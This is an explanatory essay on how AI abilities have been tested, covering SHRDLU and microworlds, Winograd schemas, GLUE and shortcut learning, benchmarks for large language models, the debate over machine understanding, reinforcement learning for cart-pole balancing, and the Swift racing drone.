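Users could teach SHRDLU some new words. In the sample dialogue, the user defines a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU then builds one. This worked because SHRDLU already had all the concepts in the definition. Winograd pointed out that it could not learn "face", as in the face of a block, this way. A face is part of an object but not an object itself, and adding that idea might require changes throughout the program's model of the world.

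The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar point in 1985 with an imaginary exchange, quoted in The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026). A user offers SHRDLU a squirt gun in return for a big red block. The word "trade" is not in SHRDLU's vocabulary, so the user defines it as a free exchange of property. "Free" is not there either, and explaining it leads to "act" and then "people". Haugeland argued that nobody can set a limit on what knowledge might matter in a trade. For example, a sensible response might depend on whether SHRDLU already had a squirt gun, since a second one would be worth less to it.

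Researchers had hoped to build many such "microworlds" and join them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), argued that this could not work because areas of life such as business and theatre make sense only against a background of shared human concerns. Combining areas would not supply that background, because each already depends on it. They reported that Winograd himself had "lost faith" in AI.

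The failure of the microworlds programme supports Dreyfus and Dreyfus's argument against writing common sense down as facts and rules. It does not show that a machine cannot acquire it in another way, and they considered learning with neural networks a possible alternative.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Winograd's thesis also contained a pair of sentences that later became the model for a test. The first is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second replaces "feared violence" with "advocated revolution". Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Both sentences have the same grammar, so readers must be using what they know about councils and protests.

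In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of paired questions. Each question has two possible answers, and changing a word or phrase switches the correct one. People should find the questions easy, while simple grammatical rules or counts of which words occur together should not help. The researchers therefore expected that a program would need to reason with common-sense knowledge to do well.

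A 2016 contest offered a $25,000 prize. The first round had 60 pronoun problems taken or adapted from ordinary text, and a program needed to score 90% to reach a second round of Winograd schemas. The best program scored 58%, compared with about 45% for guessing, so the second round never took place.

Language models then improved quickly. One method replaces the pronoun with each possible answer and picks the sentence to which the model assigns the higher probability. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% on a standard set of 273 schemas in 2019 using a method of this kind. Later that year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande, their new collection of about 44,000 similar problems, and RoBERTa then scored 90% on the original 273.

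Paul Trichelair and colleagues had already found that about 13% of the 273 schemas were easier than intended because word associations gave away the answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered WinoGrande to remove problems with such clues, and RoBERTa scored 79% on the filtered set, compared with 94% for people. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, accepted that machines had passed the test but denied that this demonstrated common-sense reasoning. Their position is reasonable, but it weakens the original proposal, which treated success as good evidence of such reasoning.

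### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Most researchers in the late 2010s compared systems on collections of tasks. Alex Wang and colleagues released GLUE in 2018, with nine tasks and a single average score. A system had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a film review was positive, whether two questions meant the same thing, and whether one sentence followed from another.

In 2019 Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman estimated a human baseline of 87.1 on the GLUE benchmark. For each task, they gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, then took the majority answer of five people. The models were trained on far more examples, with about 393,000 labelled ones for one task alone.

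Google's BERT, a neural network, scored 80.5 on GLUE in October 2018. Its developers first trained it to guess missing words in a large body of text, then fine-tuned it separately for each task by continuing the training on labelled examples. In June 2019, about 14 months after GLUE's release, a related model called XLNet scored 88.4, above the human baseline.

Wang and colleagues had already prepared a harder successor, SuperGLUE, with eight tasks. These included answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, choosing the more likely cause of an event, deciding whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, and solving Winograd schemas. The human baseline was 89.8, and the best initial system, based on BERT, scored 71.5. In January 2021, about 20 months after release, systems from Microsoft and Google scored 90.3 and 90.2.

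### High scores from shortcuts

One of the main GLUE tasks was natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. The premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" makes "A man is playing an instrument" true, makes "The man is asleep" false and leaves "The man is famous" open.

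In natural language inference, a system must judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. It should not be able to do this reliably without seeing the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of examples in SNLI, a widely used dataset, and about 53% in MultiNLI, the dataset used in GLUE. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 34% and 35%, respectively.

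The clues came from how crowdworkers wrote the examples. They saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To write a false one, they often used words such as "nobody" or "never". For a true one, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". For one that could be either true or false, they often added a detail the premise did not mention. A classifier could learn these habits without comparing the two sentences.

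Gururangan and colleagues then tested stronger systems, which saw both sentences, on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. One leading system's accuracy on SNLI fell from about 86% on the full test to 73% on these examples, which is still well above chance. The system was therefore relying on more than the clues, but its overall score had exaggerated its ability to compare sentences.

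Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen looked for a different shortcut in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). In ordinary test data, a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise usually follows from it. They built a test called HANS in which this was true only half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although it contains every word of that sentence. They generated 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs from templates, and a system only had to decide whether each hypothesis followed.

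McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older systems, all trained on MultiNLI. BERT scored about 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but when the hypothesis did not follow, it was right less than 20% of the time on each of the three main types of problem, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT improved greatly after the researchers added examples like those in HANS to its training data, so the network could learn the distinction but had not learned it from MultiNLI.

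In a follow-up study, McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen trained BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting values of its final layer and the order of the examples. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. On HANS sentences with the subject and object swapped, they scored from 0% to 66%. MultiNLI scores could not distinguish versions that had learned something about word order from those that had not.

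Later models did better on HANS. RoBERTa, which had much more initial training on general text, scored above 70% overall. Lifu Tu and colleagues (2020) traced this kind of improvement to the few examples in the ordinary training data that contradicted the shortcut. Models with more initial training learned more from those examples.

Large language models reduced the old problem but had shortcuts of their own, such as relying partly on whether a statement seemed true when the task was to decide whether it followed from another. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), Nick McKenna and colleagues paired hypotheses with unrelated premises, so the correct answer was almost always no. Models including GPT-3.5 were about twice as likely to wrongly answer yes when they classified the hypothesis as true on its own.

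### From one model per task to one model for many

A large language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It can use thousands of words of preceding text, compared with two for the trigram models of speech recognition. It assigns a probability to a whole passage by multiplying its predictions:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

During training, the penalty for each token is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if P was 50% and 4.6 if P was 1%. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the penalty.

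Predicting text well requires many different abilities because text contains examples of many tasks. In the passage "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big, so she went to buy a larger", the next word is probably "suitcase", and a model that takes "it" to mean the trophy will give that word a higher probability. Other passages contain translations, arithmetic, computer code, or questions followed by answers, and nobody has to label any of this text by hand.

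OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, could take on new language tasks without further training. A user only had to put a description of the task and a few examples in the input. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, slightly above the original BERT-based system, which had needed separate fine-tuning for each task. The best fine-tuned systems at the time were more accurate, scoring about 89.

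GPT-3 could also respond to a question by writing more questions, since that is a plausible way for a text to continue. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI added a second stage of training. People wrote good responses for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's responses. A separate model learned to predict these rankings, and its scores guided further training. People preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

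From 2024, developers made much more use of a third kind of training, in which a model writes out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers and a program rewards it for correct results. Models trained through these stages could summarise a contract, correct a program and explain a joke without a separate version for each job. For many purposes, developers could now build a language system by writing an instruction instead of collecting labelled examples and training a model.

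### Results on harder tests

Researchers soon needed harder tests for general models. MMLU, released in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. GPT-3 scored 44%, and GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023, close to the 90% that the MMLU paper estimates for experts answering in their own fields.

GPQA, released in 2023, has questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by people who held or were studying for doctorates. Other experts in the same field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite having web access and spending more than half an hour on a typical question. GPT-4 scored 39%. Researchers now mostly use the "Diamond" subset, 198 questions that experts tended to get right and others tended to get wrong. Experts recruited by OpenAI scored about 70% on this subset. In February 2026 Google reported that its model Gemini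 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%, which leaves about 11 wrong answers, so the test is nearly saturated.

Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions from specialists in subjects ranging from mathematics to ancient languages. Its organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which partly explains why those models scored below 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% without tools such as web search, and more capable models have appeared since. A perfect score may not be a sensible target, because the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined.

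### The dispute over understanding

In a 2022 survey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The researchers split almost evenly, with 51% agreeing.

The Universe of Discourse describes a simple test of Anthropic's model Claude in February 2026, based on the squirt-gun offer. Its author asked Claude to imagine a world of blocks, then offered to trade a squirt gun for a red block. Claude replied that it had no way to accept a squirt gun but could simply add a red block if the author wanted one. When the author proposed that each of them just declare who owned what, Claude agreed and joked that it might use the squirt gun to threaten uncooperative pyramids. It also explained that a large block would fall off a pyramid's point, which SHRDLU would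 have needed a separate simulation to discover.

The author concluded that Claude must contain a general model of the world. One conversation is limited evidence, especially since Haugeland's book had been in print for four decades and Claude may have learned from discussions of the example. But the proposal about ownership was the author's own, and Claude's reply to it made sense. The whole exchange is hard to explain as recall of a stored answer, and ELIZA's rules could not have produced it.

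Experiments on models' internal activity provide a different kind of evidence. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to match. This shows that training on sequences can produce an internal representation of what the sequences describe, which the model uses to make predictions, at least for a game with 64 squares and fixed rules.

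Sceptics point to errors that a person who understood the material would not make. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that some of the fruit was smaller than average. Some models subtracted the small fruit from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points across the models tested, and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest.

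These results show that a correct answer to one version of a question does not guarantee a correct answer to another. They are weaker evidence about models as a whole, because they come from 2023 and 2024 and the size of the effect varied greatly between models. People also find some facts easier to recall in one direction than in the other, and irrelevant numbers mislead some schoolchildren.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however low its error rate, because meaning links words to something outside language. They imagined an octopus that listens in on messages between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them. If the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend themselves with sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it has never encountered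 a bear or a stick.

Current language models, trained on far more text than the octopus overheard, can give sensible advice about bears, so the practical part of this prediction was wrong for them. Many models now also learn from images, which the argument does not cover. Bender and Koller could still reply that giving useful advice is not the same as understanding. But if no answer could count as evidence of understanding, no language test can settle the dispute.

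## Balancing a pole on a cart

It is much easier to judge whether a program has balanced a pole than whether it has understood a sentence. The pole is hinged to the top of a small wheeled cart, and a controller pushes the cart left and right along a short track. The controller fails if the pole falls or the cart reaches either end of the track. Engineers use the task as a standard example because walking on two legs and aiming a rocket also involve keeping something unstable upright. AI researchers have used it since the 1960s to study programs that learn by trial and error. The task is fully bounded and small enough to work through completely.

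### The physics of the task

Most researchers simulate the cart instead of building one. In the version that Anderson describes in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (1987), the cart has a mass of 1 kg, and the pole is one metre long with a mass of 0.1 kg. Four state variables describe the situation at any moment:

- x, the cart's position, in metres to the right of the centre of the track
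- v, the cart's speed to the right
- θ, the pole's angle from vertical, positive when it leans right
- ω, the pole's angular speed, positive when it is turning to the right

The controller reads these four numbers fifty times a second and each time pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. It cannot push more gently or do nothing. A trial ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart is more than 2.4 metres from the centre.

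Two equations give the pole's angular acceleration, α, and the cart's acceleration, a:

α = [g sin θ − cos θ × (F + mLω² sin θ) / M] / [L × (4/3 − m cos² θ / M)]

a = [F + mL(ω² sin θ − α cos θ)] / M

Here F is the force, g is 9.8 m/s², m is the pole's mass, M is the mass of cart and pole together (1.1 kg), and L is half the pole's length. The term g sin θ represents gravity pulling the pole further over. The term with F has the opposite sign because pushing the cart to the right swings the pole to the left. The simulator updates the state in steps of 0.02 seconds. One push on an upright, motionless pole changes the cart's speed by about 0.2 metres per second and the pole's angular speed by about 17 degrees per second.

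To see how fast an uncontrolled pole falls, fix the hinge in place. The first equation then shrinks to α = (3g / 4L) sin θ. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so α ≈ 14.7θ. An angle that accelerates away from zero in proportion to its own size ends up growing exponentially, at a rate equal to the square root of that factor:

√14.7 ≈ 3.8 per second

A small tilt therefore doubles about every 0.18 seconds (ln 2 divided by 3.8) once the pole is falling. A pole released from rest at a tilt of 1 degree starts more slowly, taking 0.34 seconds to reach 2 degrees and 0.83 seconds to reach the 12-degree limit.

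The controller makes about nine decisions in each doubling time, enough to correct a mistake if it acts early. But if it always pushes in the same direction, an upright pole topples in about nine steps.

### A rule with four numbers

A controller's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into an action. A very simple policy multiplies each state variable by a fixed number and adds the results to get the force. Anderson (1986), in *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems*, notes that one standard method of optimal control leads to a law of this form. With x in metres and θ in radians, the following numbers work:

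F = 1x + 2v + 30θ + 7ω

Near vertical, the equations of motion simplify to α ≈ 15.8θ − 1.46F and a ≈ 0.98F − 0.72θ. The factor is now 15.8 instead of 14.7 because the cart can roll. If only the two pole terms of the rule are used, the first equation becomes

α ≈ 15.8θ − 1.46 × (30θ + 7ω) ≈ −28θ − 10ω

The sign in front of θ has changed from plus to minus, so the pole now behaves as if a spring were pulling it back to vertical. The ω term acts like friction and stops the pole from swinging forever.

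With these two terms alone, the pole stays up but the cart can drift until it hits the end of the track. The terms in x and v prevent this. When the cart is to the right of the centre, they push it further right, which seems wrong but tips the pole to the left, so the controller then has to move the cart left to stay under it. With the cart one metre to the right, the rule balances the pole about 2 degrees to the left of vertical, and the cart returns to the centre as it keeps moving under the pole.

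To check that all four terms work together, put the rule into both simplified equations and look for motions that grow or shrink as e^(st). The possible values of s are the solutions of

s⁴ + 8.3s³ + 27.2s² + 28.7s + 14.3 = 0

They are approximately −3.5 ± 2.2i and −0.67 ± 0.63i. The real parts are all negative, so every small disturbance dies away, and its slowest-decaying part halves about once a second. In the standard task, the controller can use only the sign of the same sum, pushing right when it is positive and left when it is negative. Anderson points out that a linear rule is enough as long as the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical.

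An engineer who knows the masses and lengths can calculate such numbers before the cart moves. Engineers also build adaptive controllers for processes that change. Larsson (1993), in *Adaptation and Learning*, explains that these start from a standard controller and keep adjusting its settings, using the difference between the observed behaviour and a model's. The programs that made pole balancing well known in AI started with no equations and no model, and their only feedback was a signal that the pole had fallen or the cart had hit the end of its track.

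### BOXES

Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published their learning program BOXES in 1968. It divides the range of each state variable into a few intervals. Each combination of intervals is a "box", for example "cart near the centre and moving slowly, pole leaning slightly right and falling fast". The 1968 program had 225 boxes. Each box has a setting, left or right, and the program pushes the cart in that direction whenever the state falls inside the box. The program learns to balance the pole by finding a good setting for every box that matters.

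UNSW's *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart*, a teaching page from the University of New South Wales, gives a later version of the procedure. Each box keeps four running totals:

- for left pushes, the number of times the program has made one there and the total number of steps the pole then stayed up
- the same two totals for right pushes

During a trial, the program notes the time at which it enters each box. When the pole falls, the program calculates how long the pole stayed up after each entry and adds these times to the totals for the box's current setting. It then compares the average times for left and right pushes and gives the box the setting with the higher average. Before each update, the program multiplies the old totals by about 0.99 so that early experience, gained when the other boxes had poor settings, gradually counts for less.

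For example, a box set to "left" might have recorded 10 left pushes with a total survival time of 1,000 steps and 8 right pushes with a total of 720, for averages of 100 and 90. In the next trial, the program enters the box at steps 70 and 90, and the pole falls at step 100, so the survival times are 30 and 10 steps. The left total becomes 0.99 × 1,000 + 40 = 1,030, and the left count becomes 0.99 × 10 + 2 = 11.9. The left average falls to about 87, below the right average, which is still 90, so the box switches to "right".

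*Learning by State Recurrence Detection*, by Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal, reports that BOXES could balance the pole for 72,000 steps after 600 trials. An obvious weakness of the method is that when two pushes both come shortly before a fall, it gives them the same short survival time, even if only one of them caused the fall. Only averages over many trials separate the two. BOXES also learns nothing until a trial ends, so it learns less often as its balancing improves.

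### The actor and the critic

The credit assignment problem is deciding which of many earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result, and it also arises in games. Rosen and colleagues explain that Arthur Samuel's checkers program could easily credit the moves that made a triple jump, but finding the earlier moves that had made the jump possible was much harder.

Reinforcement learning covers methods that face this problem. The learner receives a payoff that depends on what happens, but nobody tells it which action was correct. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, define its aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

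r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the payoff at one step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later payoffs count for less. In pole balancing, the payoff is −1 for a failure and 0 at every other step, so a later fall gives a higher return. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 for a fall at the next step, −0.39 for a fall ten steps away, and about −0.006 for a fall one second away.

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) introduced a learner with two parts, now usually called the actor and the critic. Both used the same 162 boxes, made from three intervals each for the cart's position, its speed and the pole's angular speed, and six for the pole's angle. For each box, the actor stored a tendency to push left or right, with some randomness so that it kept trying both. The critic stored a prediction, p, of the return from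 each box.

After every step, the critic computes a signal that measures whether things have turned out better or worse than it predicted:

signal = r + γ × p(new box) − p(old box)

If the pole has fallen, there is no new box and the middle term is zero. The critic then moves its prediction for the old box part of the way in the direction of the signal. The actor uses the same signal to make the push just made more likely in that box if the signal is positive and less likely if it is negative.

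The first few updates show how the critic assigns blame to earlier steps. All predictions start at 0, and the critic moves them by half the signal at each update.

1. The pole falls from box A. The signal is −1, so the prediction for A becomes −0.5.
2. In a later trial, a push in box B leads to box A. The signal is 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.45, so the prediction for B becomes −0.225. The actor becomes less likely to make that push in B, even though the pole is still up.
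3. From A, a lucky push leads to box C, whose prediction is still 0. The signal is 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5, so the actor becomes more likely to make that push in A.

Over many trials, the warning spread to boxes further and further from the fall. The 1983 learner also kept a fading record of recent boxes and pushes, so each signal changed several of them, with the largest changes to the most recent. It could therefore learn throughout a trial, while BOXES could learn only at the end.

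Rosen and colleagues report that the 1983 learner balanced the pole for over 60,000 steps, or 20 minutes of simulated time, within 100 trials. They then ran it ten times with the critic and ten times without. After 100 trials, the actor alone lasted an average of 1,578 steps, about half a minute. With the critic, the average was 131,297 steps, about 44 minutes. The exact ratio of 83 to 1 means little, because trials stopped at 500,000 steps and the averages can depend on a few runs that reached that limit. But the actor and the boxes were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the critic was responsible for most of the success.

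Rosen and colleagues did even better without a critic. They rewarded the actor whenever it returned to a box it had already visited in the same trial, with more reward for a quicker return, and the average rose to 400,736 steps. This reward suits the task because a pole that keeps returning to the same few positions is balanced. It would suit a delivery robot less well, since the robot could earn the reward by driving in circles.

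### What the designer supplied

The 1983 learner did not have the equations of motion, but its designers gave it a great deal of help. They chose the four variables, which together contain everything needed to predict the pole's next movement, and the simulator supplied them without noise or delay. They also chose where to divide each variable into intervals, which determined the size of the boxes. A box that is too large includes states that need opposite pushes, while boxes that are too small make the program learn the same push separately for many of them.

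Anderson's 1987 experiment suggests roughly how much the boxes helped. Anderson gave the actor and critic the four variables as plain numbers and had them learn with neural networks. By the end of training, networks with a single layer lasted about 16 steps on average, compared with 12 for random pushes. Networks with an extra layer, which could form their own combinations of the variables, reached an average of 120,000 steps, or 40 minutes, but only after about 8,000 failures. The learner with ready-made boxes typically needs about 70 trials to reach 10,000 steps. Part of this difference is due to Anderson starting each trial from a random position and deliberately shifting the numbers to make the task harder.

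The single layer failed because of the critic, which in this task must compute a more complex function than the one needed to choose a push. Choosing a push only requires a weighted sum of the variables, which one layer can compute. Predicting failure requires a function that is highest when the pole is upright and still and falls on both sides, but a weighted sum can only slope in one direction.

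People also tuned the learning programs. Anderson tried about 30 sets of learning rates and other settings before the final runs, and the 8,000 failures do not include any from those tests.

The 1983 learner was also helped by physics that stayed the same. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, 1985), it trained on the standard pole until it balanced for 10,000 steps, then continued with a changed one. The table compares the average number of failures under this approach with the average when learning the changed task from scratch.

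| Change | Failures from scratch | Failures on the standard task, then after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times as heavy | 86 | 68, then 20 |
| Pole two-thirds as long and heavy | 119 | 67, then 6 |
| Track 2 metres long instead of 4.8 | more than 250 | 64, then 18 in three stages |

Earlier training helped, and for the shorter pole and track, learning the standard task first was quicker than starting with the harder one. But each change caused new failures, because the settings learned for one pole did not fully suit another. The learner also had trouble when one push was stronger than the other, as on a sloping track. A controller trained on one slope did not work well on the opposite slope, and learned to handle both only after alternating between them several times.

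The simulator signaled each failure immediately and set up the pole again, so a program could fail thousands of times without harm. In 1992, Jervis and Fallside tested the 1983 learner on physical equipment. They believed this was the first time a reinforcement learning controller had learned on a real pole in real time. *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller* reports that the learner improved with practice, but that they had to set some of its parameters carefully by hand. They concluded that this limited such controllers to small problems, which other methods would probably handle better.

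### From a pole to a satellite

Sammut and Michie (1991), in *Controlling a Black-Box Simulation of a Spacecraft*, tried to apply what BOXES had learned about the pole to a very different machine. A commercial client gave them a simulation of a satellite in low orbit but withheld the equations. The satellite had to turn to a required orientation and hold it while the thin atmosphere disturbed it. It started 10 degrees off in each of yaw, roll and pitch, and was turning slowly. The controller had to bring each angle to within 3 degrees of the target, and the rate of turning close to zero, using as little propellant as possible.

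Sammut and Michie had already combined the boxes from many successful pole-balancing runs and simplified them into a short, readable rule. The rule checks the pole's angular speed, then the pole's angle, then the cart's speed and finally the cart's position. At the first value outside a set range, it makes the corresponding push and skips the remaining checks. It checks the pole before the cart because the pole causes failure sooner.

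For the satellite, they kept this form and replaced the variables. They put pitch first because it changed fastest without control, followed by roll and yaw, and chose the thresholds by hand, slightly inside the client's limits. The rule worked the first time but was slow, partly because it could fire only one thruster at a time. They then split it into three rules, one for each direction, which was faster but still used a lot of propellant because the thrusters were always fully on or off. For the third version, they drew up a table of 15 boxes for each direction and filled in the thrust by hand, allowing zero, a quarter, half or full thrust. They also increased the thrust for some pitch corrections after noticing that the satellite was harder to turn in that direction.

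| Controller | Seconds until under control | Propellant used |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all three directions | 8,700 | 11.2 units |
| A separate rule for each direction | 4,090 | 7.68 units |
| Separate tables with graded thrust | 5,290 | 1.66 units |

The client said the final version was slightly better than its own controller, which engineers had designed with full knowledge of the equations. The work took less than two days.

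This is an impressive result for the form of the rule, but the learning program, BOXES, never ran on the satellite and had no means of discovering how the two tasks were alike or how they differed. People noticed the similarity, chose the new variables and thresholds, and worked out why each version performed poorly. They also had to drop part of what they had carried over from the pole. Sammut and Michie write that the comparison gave them the false idea that the controller should check the variables in strict order.

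### What a perfect score certifies

Researchers today mostly use a version called CartPole-v1, which has the same masses, force and limits, and stops after 500 steps, or ten seconds. Each run always starts with the pole close to upright and both the pole and cart nearly still. A perfect score means that a controller kept this pole within 12 degrees of upright and this cart on its track for ten seconds from such a start.

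A perfect score does not show that the controller can balance the same pole from other starting positions. Sammut and Michie found that after one successful run, BOXES could usually control the pole well in only a small part of the possible states. It had steered the pole into that region and kept it there, and it could fail quickly if it started somewhere else. A perfect score also does not show whether the controller can handle longer poles, sloping tracks or a pole that starts by hanging down. The last of these requires a more complicated rule than a weighted sum.

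Balancing the pole also does not show that the controller has a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict the effects of its actions. The rule with four numbers balances the pole without predicting anything. The 1983 critic does predict failure, but not where the pole or cart will be next. Theoretical work linking competence to a world model concerns agents that can reach many different goals, whereas this controller has only one. Anderson interpreted part of what a network had learned as meaning that the pole is "falling to the right", but added that the network had no concept of falling or of right.

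A perfect score does not prove that a program learned anything. *The Difficulty of Cartpole* (2020), a programmer's blog post, describes 2,000 games played by choosing each push at random. Most lasted between 10 and 30 steps, and the longest lasted 104. The programmer then tried small neural networks with random, untrained connections. Most were little better than random pushes, but a few played perfect games. This can happen because a fixed network pushes consistently in similar situations, and many different settings of the connections give a workable rule. A learning program can therefore reach the maximum score by trying enough random networks.

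Other benchmarks have the same problem. Wong, de Nobel and colleagues (2024) found in *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* that policies with a single linear layer do well on many benchmarks that researchers use to test much larger networks. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a method can handle tasks where a linear rule fails.

Pole balancing is still useful for checking learning algorithms because a trial takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer and the programmer knows that a simple solution exists. If a new learning program cannot find one, the likely cause is a mistake in the code or badly chosen settings. The task also isolates the problem of delayed failure. The division into actor and critic used in pole balancing later helped solve this problem in harder tasks, including champion-level drone racing.

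The pole is also useful because researchers have already tried so many methods on it, which is why Whitley and colleagues chose it to compare the 1983 critic with genetic algorithms. These algorithms improve a population of controllers by selection and random variation. However, Geva and Sitte (1993) pointed out in *Performance of temporal differences and reinforcement learning in the cart-pole experiment* that most neural-network methods for learning control lacked a standard measure of performance. Some researchers started every trial with the pole upright and others at a random angle, and success could mean balancing it for 10,000 steps or 500,000. The difference between learning in 70 trials and learning in 8,000 may therefore reflect differences in the task as much as in the algorithm.

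## Drone racing and table tennis

Between 2022 and 2026, three machines beat expert humans at drone racing and table tennis. All three learned to control their movements by reinforcement learning in a simulator. In simulated pole balancing, the controller receives the exact state of the pole and cart. A racing drone, however, has to estimate its position from camera images, and a table tennis robot has to estimate the flight of a spinning ball, with hundredths of a second to act. Both tasks are still bounded, but a human opponent can do things the designers did not plan for.

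### Swift

Drone racing pilots steer small four-propeller aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from the drone's camera on a headset. For years, autonomous drones were much slower than human pilots. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) gives a top speed of 0.6 metres per second for the first autonomous competition, in 2016. In a 2019 contest, the two best teams' drones still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot.

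*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone that could race against champions. It carries a camera and a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. A program combines their data to estimate how far the drone has moved, but small errors add up, especially when fast flight blurs the images. To correct these errors, Swift uses a neural network to find the corners of the gates in each image, then calculates its position from the corners and a map of the track.

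The policy is a second, small neural network. Its input is 31 numbers describing the drone's position, speed and orientation, the corners of the next gate, and the previous command. It outputs the total thrust and the turning rate around each axis, the same commands a human pilot gives.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained this policy on 100 simulated drones at once. At every step, a drone earned a reward for getting closer to the next gate, with smaller rewards for keeping the gate in view and flying smoothly. Crashing brought a penalty. The policy therefore got feedback much more often than in pole balancing. As in the 1983 pole balancer, a critic predicted future rewards. Swift's critic also received the drone's exact position and speed, which the policy did not. The critic could use this extra information because only the policy has to work on the real drone. The 100 million training steps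 took 50 minutes on one workstation. At Swift's real rate of 100 commands a second, they would have taken about 12 days of flying.

### Correcting the simulator

A policy that flies perfectly in a simulator can crash a real drone, because real air, motors and cameras behave differently. Kaufmann and colleagues corrected their simulator in four steps:

1. They trained a first policy in the uncorrected simulator.
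2. They flew it on the real track for about 50 seconds in total, while an external motion-capture system measured the drone's exact position.
3. They compared Swift's own position estimates with the exact ones, and the simulator's predicted accelerations with the real ones.
4. They added models of both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

The position errors were partly random, so the simulator drew a different plausible set for each run. It estimated the acceleration errors, which were mostly repeatable, by averaging the errors from the five most similar moments in the recorded flights.

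Kaufmann and colleagues tested in simulation how much the corrections mattered. With perfect position estimates and simple physics, a conventional controller following a precomputed path flew the fastest lap. With realistic position errors or realistic aerodynamics, neither that controller nor either of two learned policies trained without the corrections could finish a lap. Swift finished in every condition and was only slightly slower in the realistic ones.

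### Fifteen wins in 25 races

Swift raced Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper, who had all won national or international titles. The course had seven gates, and each race was three laps of 75 metres. The pilots had a week to practise, and their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion. Swift used no motion capture during the races.

Swift won 5 of 9 races against Vanover, 4 of 7 against Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Schaepper. Kaufmann and colleagues report a best time of 17.465 seconds for Swift and 17.956 for Vanover, the fastest human. The overall record of 15 wins in 25 races supports the claim that Swift raced at champion level, but not that it was clearly better than the champions. If each race had been a coin toss, Swift would have had about a 21% chance of winning at least 15.

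Only two of Swift's ten losses came from flying slower. In four, it hit a gate, and in the other four it collided with the opponent. Swift had no information about the other drone and flew just as aggressively when it was well ahead, while human pilots could slow down to protect a lead. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that human pilots can often recover from a crash but Swift could not, and that a change in lighting could make it fail.

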